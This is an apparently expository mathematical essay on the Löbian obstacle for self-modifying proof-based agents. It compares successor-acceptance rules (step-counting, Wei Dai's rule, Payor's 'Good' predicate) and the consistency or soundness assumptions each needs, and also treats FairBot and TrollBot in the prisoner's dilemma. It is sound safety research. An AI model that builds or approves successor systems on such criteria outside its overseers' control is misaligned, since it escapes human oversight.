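Since X is a loser, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" is true for every Y, so PA has not proved anything false. X accepts N because of this conditional, which holds because accepting N makes X a loser. The rule fails even if PA is completely sound, so trusting PA more would not help. In the prisoner's dilemma, Löb's theorem leads to a sentence that both players want to be true, whereas under the conditional rule it leads to one that is true only because X has failed.

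The conditional rule is a natural one to propose. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents LaVictoire's notes as an explanation of why so many of the institute's papers cite a theorem from 1955. The example in the notes is an AI called Deep Thought 1.0, which takes only actions that it can show to have good consequences and is considering whether to build a better reasoner, Deep Thought 2.0. A commenter called V_V granted that the first machine can't prove the second one reliable, but suggested that it might be able to prove that *if* its own decisions are reliable, then so are its successor's. V_V asked whether that wasn't enough for all practical purposes.

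The proposal is not enough if "my own decisions" include the decision to build a successor based on this very proof. It is then the same as the conditional rule, so Deep Thought 1.0 will build anything.

LaVictoire answered that the proposal amounts to an inconsistent formal system and warned of "awful self-fulfilling prophecies". This objection holds for a theory S whose axioms are those of PA together with "S is consistent", because S proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Another commenter thought that V_V had meant something milder, and V_V agreed. In this milder version, the machine reasons in an ordinary theory such as PA and takes an action if it can prove that PA's consistency implies that the action is good.

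An assumption about the program itself lets it do anything, but the milder criterion, which assumes only that PA is consistent, is harmless. Proving "if PA is consistent, then φ" in PA is the same as proving φ in the theory PA + "PA is consistent", which is sound if PA is. However, a program that accepts Y when this larger theory proves Win(Y) is still following the proof rule, with a different theory, and the four-line argument about N applies to it unchanged. It would have to prove the larger theory consistent in order to accept itself, so the assumption about PA does not help it.

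V_V then suggested assuming the consistency of an idealised version of the machine with unlimited computing power, hoping this would let successors become stronger reasoners. The reply was that consistency depends on a theory's axioms and rules of inference, which more computing power doesn't change. V_V countered that a prover with limited resources might never reach a contradiction that a larger one would find. This is true, but it gives the smaller prover no way to prove that the larger one is safe.

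### A sentence that licenses itself

An attempt from 2013 to repair A1's action criterion has a similar fault. Recall that Safe(a) is the claim that if the agent performs action a, the outcome is acceptable. The aim was to let the agent act on a proof of Safe(a), or on a proof that such a proof exists, or on a proof that there is a proof that such a proof exists, to any depth. The diagonal lemma seems to offer a way to cover all these cases with one sentence. For each action a, it supplies a sentence ψ(a) such that the agent's theory T proves

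ψ(a) ↔ Safe(a) ∨ □ψ(a).

The sentence ψ(a) means that a is safe or ψ(a) is itself provable in T. The agent performs a if T proves ψ(a). By Löb's theorem, T proves ψ(a) for every action a, because T proves that ψ(a) follows from its own provability. A proof of ψ(a) therefore doesn't require a proof of Safe(a), although the self-reference may seem to make one necessary.

Suppose ψ(a) is the sentence "a is safe, or ψ(a) is provable in T". The second half alone gives T ⊢ □ψ(a) → ψ(a), and Löb's theorem then gives T ⊢ ψ(a) for every action a, whether safe or not. Without the first half, ψ(a) would be Henkin's sentence, which expresses only its own provability.

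Again, the agent proves nothing false. T proves ψ(a), so "a is safe, or I am provable" is true whether or not a is safe. A sound theory can protect an agent only if the sentence the agent has to prove implies what we care about, and neither ψ(a) nor the conditional Win(X) → Win(Y) does.

### Counting the steps to a loss

Slepnev repaired the conditional rule by tracking how soon a program can lose. A program loses in one step if it rejects chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that rejects chocolate, in three if it accepts a program that loses in two, and so on. Fallenstein had already used a similar count in 2012, calling a program "safe for n steps" if no chain of at most n moves leads from it to self-destruction.

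Let S(n, X) mean that X cannot lose in n steps or fewer. X is a winner if S(n, X) holds for every n. The step-counting rule is:

Accept Y if and only if PA proves that for every n, if S(n, X), then S(n, Y).

In other words, PA must prove that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X can. Slepnev's summary is that X "doesn't move toward losing".

One reader took the steps to be steps of computation and offered a counterexample in which Y runs X until X finishes, then says no to chocolate. Y takes longer than X, so it seems to pass the test, but it clearly loses. Slepnev replied that the steps count acceptances, not computing time. Y loses in one step by that count and X does not, so Y fails the test.

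X accepts itself, since "if S(n, X), then S(n, X)" is trivially true for every n. It accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner, because PA then proves S(n, Y) for every n with no condition attached. If PA is sound, X is also a winner. The proof is an induction on the number of steps:

1. X cannot lose in one step, because it says yes to chocolate.
2. Suppose that X cannot lose in n steps or fewer, and let Y be any program that X accepts.
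3. By the step-counting rule, PA proves that for every m, if S(m, X), then S(m, Y).
4. PA is sound, so this is true. Taking m to be n, Y cannot lose in n steps or fewer.
5. The same goes for every program that X accepts, and X itself says yes to chocolate. So X cannot lose in n + 1 steps or fewer.

The proof needs soundness only at line 4. Whether consistency alone would keep X safe is a separate question.

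Löb's theorem does not defeat this rule as it defeated the conditional one, because accepting a successor takes a step. If PA proves the condition for Y, then X accepts Y. To get the "if provable, then true" that Löb's theorem requires, we would have to infer S(n, Y) from this and S(n, X). But if X cannot lose in n steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose in n − 1 steps.

X still can't prove that it is a winner. A winner must reject N, and X could not reject N if PA were inconsistent, so PA cannot prove Win(X) without proving its own consistency. The same limit applied to the proof rule. Because Win(X) is unprovable, a program with the proof rule would reject X. The step-counting program accepts itself without proving that it is a winner, but someone outside the system who believes that PA is sound can show this by the induction above.

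The rule also accepts modified versions of X, which can be shown using Löb's theorem. Suppose X′ is a rewritten program that applies the step-counting rule with its own source code in place of X's. Let E be the sentence that, for every n, S(n, X) holds exactly when S(n, X′) does. If PA proves E, then the two programs' conditions for accepting any Y are provably equivalent, so they accept the same successors and E is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA ⊢ □E → E, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ E. X and X′ therefore accept each other, whereas programs that accept only exact copies of themselves would reject each other if their code differed.

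### Accepting only what one already accepts

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who wrote often on such problems, sent Slepnev another rule by email:

Accept Y if and only if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts.

X accepts itself, since it outputs yes and accepts only what X accepts. The safety proof again assumes that PA is sound, but it doesn't use counting. If X accepts Y, then Y outputs yes, and X accepts every program that Y accepts. Those programs therefore output yes too, and X accepts all of their successors. X would accept every program in the chain, however long it is.

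For some programs, Dai's rule relies on Löb's theorem to reach a sensible answer. Take a program Q that outputs yes and accepts only exact copies of itself. X accepts Q exactly when PA proves that X accepts every program Q accepts, so "X accepts Q" is equivalent to its own provability in PA. It is another Henkin sentence, so PA proves it by Löb's theorem, and X accepts Q.

Slepnev left readers to work out whether programs with these last two rules accept each other. He mentioned only that he had found a program that step-counting accepts and Dai's rule does not. One such program, Y, can be built using a second program, Z. Let Z say yes to chocolate if PA is consistent and no otherwise, and let Z accept no program. Let Y always say yes to chocolate, and let it accept only Z, and only if PA is consistent. Both programs can use the oracle to check whether PA is consistent. PA proves that Y is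 a winner, because Y accepts Z only when Z says yes. Step-counting therefore accepts Y.

For Dai's program to accept Y, PA would have to prove that if PA is consistent, then Dai's program accepts Z. But Dai's program accepts Z only if PA proves that Z outputs yes, which means proving PA's consistency. PA also proves the second incompleteness theorem for itself, which states that if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. So if Dai's program accepted Y, PA would prove that PA is inconsistent, which a sound theory can't do. Dai's rule therefore rejects Y, even though PA proves that Y is a winner.

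It follows that Dai's program rejects the step-counting program, which accepts something that Dai's does not. The step-counting program, however, accepts Dai's. To prove this, let D be the sentence that the step-counting program accepts every program that Dai's accepts. If PA proves D, then any program that Dai's accepts provably outputs yes and provably accepts only programs that the step-counting program accepts. Such a program can't lose in fewer steps than the step-counting program, which therefore accepts it, so D is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D. The step-counting program can then verify that Dai's program outputs yes and accepts only programs that the step-counting program accepts, so it accepts Dai's program.

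### Successors and other actions

Exact copying, step-counting and Dai's rule all require a program to refer to its own source code. Dai had tried such rules in 2012, in the comments on Fallenstein's post. His program accepted versions of itself that used stronger extensions of PA, and optimised versions that were provably equivalent to it. Yudkowsky replied that he and Herreshoff had considered such approaches, and that all of them treated "modify self" differently from "do something in environment". An agent of this sort might be willing to rewrite its own code but have no grounds for building an identical machine out of transistors, because the special rule would not apply to a machine built by ordinary actions.

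Yudkowsky also worried that the parent might have to know exactly what its child would do, in which case the child could not be smarter than the parent. A commenter answered with a version of the game in which the opponent encrypts each program. Decryption takes longer in every round, and the time limit grows to match. The first program doesn't have enough time to work out what its later successors will do, but a self-referring rule still works once each program has a decryption step. The example shows that such rules don't depend on predicting the successor's moves.

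It does not address the point about ordinary actions. The chocolate problem can't address it either, because its questions about chocolate and successors are separate. Suppose we added a third question, "Would you like to press this button?", where pressing the button starts program Y. None of the rules for accepting successors would apply, though Y would be just as free to refuse chocolate. A1 faces questions like this all the time, and to use the step-counting rule, it would first have to recognise which of its actions create a successor.

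## What consistency guarantees and what it does not

Slepnev's proof that the step-counting program is a winner assumes at every step that PA is sound. Many action criteria need only a weaker assumption, which depends on the logical form of the sentence the agent has to prove before it acts.

### Provable "never" claims are true

**Theorem.** Suppose T contains basic arithmetic. Then T is consistent exactly when every "never" claim that T proves is true.

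If T proves a false "never" claim, then T is inconsistent, because T also proves a counterexample to the claim by direct calculation. Conversely, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including false "never" claims.

*Back to Basics* (Smith, 2009) gives this proof and shows that "basic arithmetic" can be as weak as Q, the system without induction. Gödel had already remarked in a late note that the two properties are trivially equivalent for the usual systems. He called the truth of provable "never" claims "outer consistency". The background was Hilbert's hope of showing, by uncontroversial reasoning, that the more daring parts of infinitary mathematics are safe to use. Smith considers outer consistency a natural minimum requirement for calling a theory safe.

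Suppose a program computes the successive states of an agent's world, and T can reproduce any finite stretch of that computation. The agent performs an action a only if T proves "if I perform a, no harm ever follows". This statement is a "never" claim, because a finite history in which the agent performs a and harm follows would refute it. So if T is consistent, the agent never performs a harmful action.

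T does not have to be sound for this. Let U be our earlier example of a consistent theory that proves a falsehood, PA plus "PA is inconsistent". An agent that reasons in U will be wrong about whether some searches succeed, but whenever it proves that an action never causes harm, that conclusion is true.

Consistency is also an assumption that we could discover to be false. If T is inconsistent, a long enough search through its proofs will find a contradiction, which anyone who knows elementary logic can recognise. But if T proves that some other search will succeed and it never does, running that search for any finite time won't reveal the error.

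### What the builder can prove

The theorem helps someone outside the system who believes that T is consistent. An agent inside the system can use it only if its own theory proves it, which T can do in a conditional form. For every "never" claim φ,

T ⊢ ¬□⊥ → (□φ → φ).

To see this, reason in T and suppose that □φ holds but φ is false. Then ¬φ is a true "sometime" claim. T proves that every true "sometime" claim has a proof, so □¬φ holds. Together, □φ and □¬φ give □⊥, which contradicts ¬□⊥. *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2023) lists the provability of true "sometime" claims beside the derivability conditions. D3 is the special case in which the "sometime" claim is that a proof exists.

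Logicians call the instances of the soundness schema reflection principles. The conditional above shows that T plus the consistency statement ¬□⊥ proves every reflection principle for a "never" claim. Conversely, these reflection principles imply ¬□⊥, because ⊥ counts as a "never" claim and its reflection principle, □⊥ → ⊥, is equivalent to ¬□⊥. Smith concludes that adding the single axiom ¬□⊥ to T has the same effect as adding all these reflection principles.

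This weakens the assumption needed at each step down the hierarchy of successors. In the 2013 model, A1 had to show that whatever A0 proves safe is safe, and we gave A1 the full soundness schema for A0's theory, T0. If the goal is that harm never occurs, A1 needs only T0 and the axiom that T0 is consistent. An outside observer need only believe that A1's theory is consistent. But the hierarchy still descends, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent T0 does not prove its own consistency.

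### The step-counting rule with a mistaken theory

The rules that let a program accept itself require a different kind of proof. The step-counting program X accepts Y if X's theory proves that for every n, if X cannot lose in n steps, then neither can Y. The theorem on "never" claims does not apply to this statement, because a finite calculation may not be enough to refute it when it is false. A counterexample would have to include the fact that X *never* loses in n steps.

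We can test whether consistency is enough anyway by having X look for its proofs in U instead of PA. We assume that a program loses in one step only if it outputs "no" to chocolate, so a program that runs forever without answering does not lose. We also assume that all programs answer by ordinary computation, which may include an endless search for a proof. Any "no" or acceptance then occurs after finitely many steps of computation, so "Y can lose within n steps" is a "sometime" claim.

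Recall that N says no to chocolate, and that S(n, X) means that X cannot lose in n steps or fewer. Let N₂ be a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts N but nobody else. With the box standing for provability in U, U proves each of these lines:

1. □⊥, since U proves its own inconsistency, as we saw earlier.
2. □φ, for every sentence φ, because everything follows from a contradiction.
3. X accepts N, by line 2 and the step-counting rule.
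4. For every n ≥ 2, S(n, X) is false, by line 3.
5. S(1, N₂), by running N₂.
6. For every n, if S(n, X), then S(n, N₂).

In line 6, the case n = 1 follows from line 5. For larger n, line 4 refutes the condition S(n, X), so the conditional holds whatever N₂ does. Line 6 is what X must prove before accepting N₂, so X accepts N₂. N loses in one step, N₂ loses in two, and X loses in three.

Lines 1 to 4 are false. U is consistent, and X rejects N. To accept N, X would have to prove that N does not output "no", and a consistent theory can't prove this because running N shows that it does. The same argument shows that X never accepts a program that itself says no to chocolate. Consistency therefore prevents X from losing in two steps, but not in three.

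Wei Dai's rule fails in the same way. U proves from lines 1 and 2 that Dai's program accepts everything, so every Y meets the requirement to accept only what Dai's program accepts. Dai's program accepts N₂ and loses in three steps.

The proof rule, which accepts Y only on a proof of Win(Y), still accepts only winners after the change of theory. If Y is a loser, a finite chain of acceptances leads from Y to a program that says no. Win(Y) is therefore a "never" claim, that no such chain exists, and if U proves it, it is true. U proves that N₂ is a loser, so the proof rule rejects N₂. The proof rule needs only consistency, a weaker assumption than step-counting and Dai's rule need, but unlike them it rejects its own program.

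### How much consistency a chain needs

U is consistent, but U plus "U is consistent" is not, because U proves its own inconsistency. To state what X needs, we can iterate the claim of consistency. Kogure and Kurahashi define a sequence of sentences for any theory T:

- Con⁰ is a trivial truth, 0 = 0.
- Conⁿ⁺¹ is ¬□¬Conⁿ.

Con¹ means that T is consistent, and Conⁿ⁺¹ means that T plus Conⁿ is consistent. The negation of Conⁿ is therefore □…□⊥ with n boxes. For U, Con¹ is true and Con² is false.

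The claims grow stronger as n increases. If T plus Con¹ proved Con², then T would prove that □¬Con¹ implies ¬Con¹, and by Löb's theorem T would prove ¬Con¹. So T plus Con¹ does not prove Con² unless T refutes its own consistency, as U does.

A series of test programs shows why longer chains need more of these claims. Let N₁ be N, and let each Nₖ₊₁ say yes to chocolate and accept only Nₖ. Then Nₖ loses in exactly k steps. Suppose a program with Dai's rule and theory T meets them in turn:

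- It accepts N₁ only if T proves that N₁ says yes. T also proves that N₁ says no, so this amounts to □⊥.
- It accepts N₂ if and only if T proves that it accepts N₁. This amounts to □□⊥.
- In general, it accepts Nₖ if and only if □…□⊥ holds with k boxes.

So Dai's program rejects Nₖ exactly when Conᵏ is true. If Conᵏ is false, it accepts Nₖ and loses within k + 1 steps.

These claims are also sufficient. For a program X with the step-counting rule and for every n, PA proves that Conⁿ implies S(n + 1, X). When n is 0, this holds because X accepts chocolate. Now suppose PA proves that Conⁿ⁻¹ implies S(n, X). Assume Conⁿ, and let Y be any program that X accepts.

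1. □(S(n, X) → S(n, Y)), by the step-counting rule.
2. □(Conⁿ⁻¹ → S(n, Y)), from line 1 and what we supposed.
3. If Y can lose within n steps, then □¬S(n, Y), because ¬S(n, Y) is a "sometime" claim and T proves every true one.
4. If Y can lose within n steps, then □¬Conⁿ⁻¹, from lines 2 and 3.

Conⁿ is the negation of □¬Conⁿ⁻¹, so Y cannot lose within n steps. This holds for every program that X accepts, so X cannot lose within n + 1 steps. The proof also works for Dai's rule. If T proves that Y outputs yes and accepts only what X accepts, then T also proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X.

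A theory in Smith's notes illustrates the next case after U. It adds to PA the false axiom that "PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent" is inconsistent. Smith proves that Con² is true for this theory, although it isn't Σ1-sound. The theory refutes its own Con², which makes Con³ false. A program that used this theory with Dai's rule would reject N₁ and N₂ but accept N₃, and lose in four steps.

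If T is Σ1-sound, every Conⁿ is true. Suppose one of them is false, and let Conⁿ⁺¹ be the first false one. Then T proves the negation of Conⁿ, which is the "sometime" claim that a certain proof exists. This claim is false because Conⁿ is true, but a Σ1-sound theory proves no false "sometime" claim. So Σ1-soundness is enough to make X a winner under either rule, as long as all programs answer by ordinary computation.

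*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* assumes full soundness but allows a wider class of programs. With an oracle for provability, a program can accept a successor because no proof exists. No finite run displays such an acceptance, so line 3 of the argument above fails in this case, but Slepnev's own induction still works.

Σ1-soundness is slightly stronger than the chain requires. Suppose we add to PA the false axiom that PA together with all its iterated consistency claims is inconsistent. The resulting theory proves a false "sometime" claim, yet every Conⁿ is true for it, so a step-counting program that used it would be a winner. If some Conⁿ were false, PA with one of its iterated consistency claims would prove that PA and all those claims together are consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, they would then be inconsistent.

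The same assumptions appear in the history of Gödel's first theorem. According to *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, Gödel sketched his argument for systems in which every provable formula is true, then replaced this condition with ω-consistency. He showed in detail that ω-consistency is stronger than consistency, but never explained why it is much weaker than soundness. Georg Kreisel later replaced ω-consistency with Σ1-soundness, and Smith weakens the condition further to Con², the consistency of T plus Con¹. This is the assumption that keeps X from losing in three steps.

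### Goals that something happens

So far, a program that never answers has not counted as a loser. Suppose now that a successor has to answer yes, and that never answering counts as a loss. Let K be a program that searches through all proofs in PA for a contradiction, answers yes to chocolate if it finds one, and accepts no successor. Because PA is consistent, K never finds a contradiction and so never answers.

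U proves that K's search succeeds, so it proves that K outputs "yes" and is a winner. A program that uses U accepts K under the step-counting rule and Dai's rule. It even accepts K under the proof rule, which was safe as long as only a "no" counted as a loss. The failure occurs at the first successor instead of the second.

Iterated consistency does not help here, because the last theory in the previous section satisfies every Conⁿ but proves that a search for a contradiction in PA together with all its iterated consistency claims will succeed. If a program runs that search and outputs yes when it finds a contradiction, any agent using the theory would wrongly conclude that the program eventually outputs yes. To rule out all such cases, we have to assume that T is Σ1-sound.

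A designer could avoid the stronger assumption by setting a deadline. T can settle the claim "K says yes within a billion steps" by calculation, so a consistent T proves it only if it is true. This is an option for many engineering goals, but not for those where nobody can name a useful deadline. The Goodstein machine, for example, will ring its bell for a customer who types 4, but only long after any useful deadline has passed.

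Σ1-soundness is enough for the bell machine, even though the machine's goal covers infinitely many cases. Suppose T proves that for every number the customer types, the bell eventually rings. Then for each particular number, T proves that the bell eventually rings for it. This is a "sometime" claim, so it is true if T is Σ1-sound. Since this holds for each number, the general statement is also true.

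Σ1-soundness is not enough for a goal such as "from some day on, the machine never fails again", which combines a "sometime" with a "never". No finite number of observations can confirm or refute such a claim. A Σ1-sound theory may prove a false claim of this form, so an agent that acts on such proofs needs a theory that is sound for these claims too.

### FairBot and its opponents

An agent that meets a stranger also has to decide whether to rely on it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that read each other's source code and play the game once. One of them, FairBot, follows the rule behind Löbian cooperation:

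Cooperate with Y if and only if PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot.

When two FairBots meet, PA proves that if "both cooperate" is provable, then both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that both cooperate, so each finds the proof it needs. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. The two programs can even use different theories, provided the theories share a core in which the argument works. For example, a FairBot that looks for proofs in U still cooperates with one that uses PA plus "PA is consistent". The two theories contradict each other, but both contain PA, which is enough for the argument.

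This result doesn't depend on the soundness or even the consistency of PA, because Löb's theorem supplies actual proofs for the programs to find. FairBot should also be unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, and this does require an assumption. Barasz and colleagues derive it from the soundness of PA. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states the narrower assumption that PA proves only true facts about what the programs in question output.

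If the opponent always halts, consistency is enough to keep FairBot safe. When the opponent defects against FairBot, running it takes finitely many steps and ends in "defect", so FairBot's theory can prove that the opponent defects. If the theory is consistent, it can't also prove that the opponent cooperates. Even a FairBot that uses U is therefore safe against such opponents.

The situation changes if the opponent's move depends on an unbounded search for a proof. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called TrollBot, which cooperates with a player if and only if PA proves that the player cooperates with DefectBot, the program that always defects. They use TrollBot to show that no program of this general kind does best against every opponent, but it also exploits a FairBot that looks for proofs in U:

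1. U proves that PA proves everything, so it proves that TrollBot's search succeeds and that TrollBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates with TrollBot.
3. FairBot defects against DefectBot, because U is consistent and proves that DefectBot defects.
4. PA, being sound, does not prove that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot's search never succeeds, so TrollBot defects.

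In this model, a player whose search never succeeds counts as defecting, even though no finite run shows this. "TrollBot cooperates" is a "sometime" claim, and U proves it even though it is false, just as U proves the false claim that K outputs yes.

A Σ1-sound theory would protect FairBot from TrollBot. It also protects FairBot from every modal agent, the main class of opponents that Barasz and colleagues study. A modal agent's moves depend only on which statements about the players are provable, so each move is a combination, using "and", "or" and "not", of claims that certain proofs exist. We can rewrite any such combination in the form "for every x there is a y", and a Σ1-sound theory proves no false claims of that form.

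FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it would score higher by defecting. PrudentBot refines FairBot by adding a second condition, a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. It looks for this second proof in a stronger theory, PA plus "PA is consistent". If it used PA for both proofs, it could not cooperate with copies of itself. PA cannot prove even that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and an inconsistent PA would have one. PrudentBot thus assumes that PA is consistent, but only to prove how its opponent treats DefectBot.

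Practical versions of these programs limit the length of the proofs they consider. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", searches proofs of up to k characters and then stops. Two copies cooperate if k is large enough, by a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Levine lists as open the question of how large k has to be for a specific proof system.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof assistant Lean to check results about such bounded programs. They require every program to halt against every other, and they assume throughout that the proof system is sound. Consistency would be enough to show that DupocBot is unexploitable, as long as the system can reproduce any finite run, because it can then calculate each opponent's move. A TrollBot with a limit on its search also halts, and U correctly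 proves that this TrollBot defects.

For each kind of claim, the table lists the assumption about T that makes it safe to act on a proof. It covers programs that answer by ordinary computation, including those that run unbounded searches for proofs.

| What the agent has to prove | Example | What has to hold of T |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens by a fixed deadline | A program says yes within a billion steps | Consistency |
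| Something never happens | An action never causes harm; Y is a winner, if only a "no" counts as a loss | Consistency |
| Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | X is to be safe for n + 1 steps | Conⁿ |
| Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | X is to be safe forever | Conⁿ for every n, which Σ1-soundness supplies |
| Something happens at some time | K says yes; TrollBot finds its proof | Σ1-soundness |
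| For every input, something happens at some time | The bell rings whatever number the customer types | Σ1-soundness |
| From some time on, something never happens | The machine never fails again after some day | Soundness for claims of this form |

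## Acting on a proof that a proof exists

Nik Weaver's machine M is not allowed to act on a short proof that a sentence is provable, even when the proof of the sentence itself is too long to write out. Its designer could loosen the action criterion to allow this without changing M's axioms. The designer would still have to work out whether M can approve a successor with the same looser criterion, and how reliable M's theory must be for the extra actions to be safe.

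### Layers of provability

Write □ⁿφ for φ with n boxes in front of it, so that □⁰φ is φ itself and □²φ means "it is provable that φ is provable". The 2013 attempt to repair A1's criterion, which ended in the sentence that licenses itself, started from this layered criterion:

Perform a only if, for some n, T ⊢ □ⁿSafe(a).

Acting on a proof that a proof exists only saves M time. If T is Σ1-sound and proves □φ, then □φ is true, so T proves φ. Repeating this step removes any number of boxes. With unlimited time, M would therefore find a proof of Safe(a) itself for every action a that the layered criterion allows.

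The criterion fails to tile if the designer caps the number of layers at k. A parent can read its successor's code and show that whenever the successor performs a, T proves □ⁿSafe(a) for some n up to k. The parent knows only that this proof exists, which adds another box in front, so a successor that uses all k layers leaves its parent with k + 1. A parent that may rely on k + 1 layers can approve a successor that relies on k, so the cap falls by one with each generation until the chain ends, as it did when each successor had a weaker theory.

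Removing the cap doesn't help. The parent can show only that □ⁿSafe(a) holds for some n, because n depends on what the successor will find. The criterion requires a proof for one particular n, and no single n covers everything the successor might do. We could loosen the criterion again and let agents act on a proof of "for some n, □ⁿSafe(a)". The parent of such an agent would know that this sentence is provable and would need to infer the sentence from that. By Löb's theorem, T allows this inference only if T already proves the sentence.

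No other choice of sentence avoids the difficulty. Suppose the agent performs a when T proves some sentence σ(a), so that its parent learns □σ(a) for each action the agent will take. If T does not prove □σ(a) → σ(a), the parent cannot infer σ(a) from □σ(a). If T does prove it, Löb's theorem makes σ(a) a theorem, and the criterion allows a whether or not a is safe. The sentence "a is safe, or I am provable" fails in this second way.

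### "A, or A is provable"

Weaver also describes a case that no number of provability layers covers. M proves A ∨ □A ("A, or A is provable") without proving either half. If A is true, the action is fine. If A is provable, a proof of A would have been enough for M to act. But M has no proof of A, □A, □□A or any version with more boxes, so it is still not allowed to act.

T's own consistency is an example of such an A. Either T is consistent, or T proves everything, including its own consistency. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves ¬□⊥ ∨ □¬□⊥. If T is sound, it proves neither disjunct.

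The designer could also let M act on A when T proves the disjunction A ∨ □A. For "never" claims, this has the same effect as adding an axiom. Suppose A is a "never" claim and T proves A ∨ □A. If A were false, □A would hold, and T would then prove both A and the counterexample to A. So T proves that A follows from T's consistency. Conversely, if T proves that A follows from T's consistency, it also proves A ∨ □A, because an inconsistent T would prove everything, including A. M therefore acts on the same "never" claims as an agent that uses T plus "T is consistent" and keeps the original, strict criterion. Whether we describe this M as having a looser rule or a stronger theory, its parent needs to know more than M does.

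### What an extra layer costs

Let φ be the claim "a never causes harm", and suppose φ is false but □ⁿφ (φ with n boxes in front of it) is true. A finite computation refutes φ, so T proves ¬φ, and a proof of φ in T would therefore yield a proof of ⊥. T can carry out the same reasoning about its own proofs, and about its proofs about those proofs, so □ⁿφ implies □ⁿ⊥.

An agent that acts on a proof of □ᵏφ relies on k + 1 boxes, counting the proof it holds. If φ is false, then so is Conᵏ⁺¹, the (k + 1)th claim in the series that begins with T's consistency. Acting directly on a proof of φ (k = 0) is therefore safe if T is consistent. Each additional box requires one more claim from the series, and allowing any number of boxes requires every claim in it, all of which Σ1-soundness implies.

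An agent that uses U, which is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", does no harm as long as it acts only on proofs that an action never causes harm. But U proves □φ, the statement that φ is provable, for every φ. So if the agent is also allowed to act on proofs that such a proof exists, it could take any action, including a harmful one.

### A goal with the box inside

The layered criterion loosens what counts as a justification but keeps the property that an agent has to establish. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) changes that property as well, using the chocolate problem as its setting. Payor represents each program by a sentence of T that is true when the program's answer is yes, and expects the results to carry over to programs that search for proofs.

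The proof rule, which accepts Y when T proves Win(Y), rejects its own program. Payor replaces Win with a new property:

Good(X) holds if and only if X says yes to chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, □Good(Y).

The new rule is:

Accept Y if and only if T ⊢ Good(Y).

The definition of Good mentions Good, but only inside the box, so the diagonal lemma supplies a formula that satisfies it. Let X be a program that says yes to chocolate and uses the new rule. T proves each of these lines:

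1. X says yes to chocolate, by its code.
2. For every Y, if X accepts Y, then □Good(Y), by the new rule.
3. Good(X), from lines 1 and 2 by the definition of Good.

Since T proves Good(X), X accepts itself. To prove Good(X), X only has to show that a proof of each successor's goodness will exist when that successor appears, which its own rule guarantees. Proving Win(X) would require showing that the successors will actually behave well.

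The proof that good programs are winners must still come from outside T, and for it Payor assumes that T is sound. If X is good and accepts Y, then T proves Good(Y), so by soundness Y is good. Repeating the argument along a chain of acceptances shows that every program in the chain is good and therefore says yes to chocolate.

Without the assumption, self-acceptance guarantees little. The three-line proof never uses the reliability of T, so it also shows that a program using U accepts itself. U also proves □Good(Y) for every Y, so the second half of the definition rules nothing out. The program then accepts any program that U can prove says yes to chocolate, including one whose only successor refuses chocolate.

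### An old rule in a new notation

Löb's theorem makes all the solutions to an equation like the one for Good provably equivalent. A reader of Payor's post had objected that such an equation usually has infinitely many solutions, so a program might trust exact copies of itself but reject a variant built on another solution. The reader soon withdrew the objection because of this equivalence.

Let Good and Good′ be two solutions, and let E be the sentence stating that they hold of the same programs. If T proves E, then T proves Good(Y) exactly when it proves Good′(Y). The two definitions then impose the same condition on every program, so E is true. This argument can be formalized in T, so T ⊢ □E → E, and by Löb's theorem T ⊢ E.

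This uniqueness implies that Payor's rule accepts exactly the same programs as the rule that Wei Dai sent to Slepnev. Under that rule, a program D accepts Y if and only if T proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only what D accepts. Let G(Y) be the sentence that T has to prove. D accepts a program Z exactly when □G(Z), so we can replace "accepts only what D accepts" in G(Y) with "for every Z that Y accepts, □G(Z)". The result is the equation that defines Good, so by uniqueness G and Good are provably equivalent.

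Payor's rule then needs the same outside assumption as Dai's. For programs that answer by ordinary computation, Σ1-soundness is enough, and it is weaker than the full soundness that Payor assumes.

Payor credits the idea to Giles, who had suggested it 13 years earlier in a comment on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. The danger in that discussion is a program that self-destructs. A program is "quasi-safe" if it does not self-destruct at the start, PA proves that it does not self-destruct after one step, PA proves that PA proves that it does not self-destruct after two steps, and so on. Unfolding the definition of Good produces the same pattern, with one more box for each generation. Giles claimed that outsiders with a stronger proof system can show that quasi-safe programs are safe, and that some program which accepts provably quasi-safe programs is itself quasi-safe. A commenter in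 the same thread suspected that the idea was closely related to an approach Dai had proposed there.

### What the new rule accepts

Payor sketches a proof that the new rule accepts everything the proof rule accepted. Let F be the sentence that for every X, if T proves Win(X), then T proves Good(X). Suppose that T proves F and that T proves Win(X) for some X.

1. T proves that X says yes to chocolate and that every Y it accepts is a winner.
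2. T also proves that if X accepts Y, then □Win(Y), because the proof of Win(X) becomes a proof of Win(Y) once T has confirmed that X accepts Y.
3. Since T proves F, it can replace □Win(Y) in line 2 by □Good(Y).
4. T therefore proves that X says yes and that □Good(Y) holds for every Y it accepts, which is Good(X).

So F follows from its own provability, and by Löb's theorem F is provable. X also accepts a program that uses the old proof rule, because everything such a program accepts is provably good.

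Line 2 assumes that whenever X accepts Y, T can confirm it. This holds if acceptance is a "sometime" claim. The assumption can fail for programs that consult an oracle and accept a successor because no proof of something exists. One example is the program that step-counting accepts and Dai's rule rejects. PA proves that this program is a winner, but Payor's rule is equivalent to Dai's and so rejects it too. Payor's claim must therefore be restricted to programs whose acceptances T can verify.

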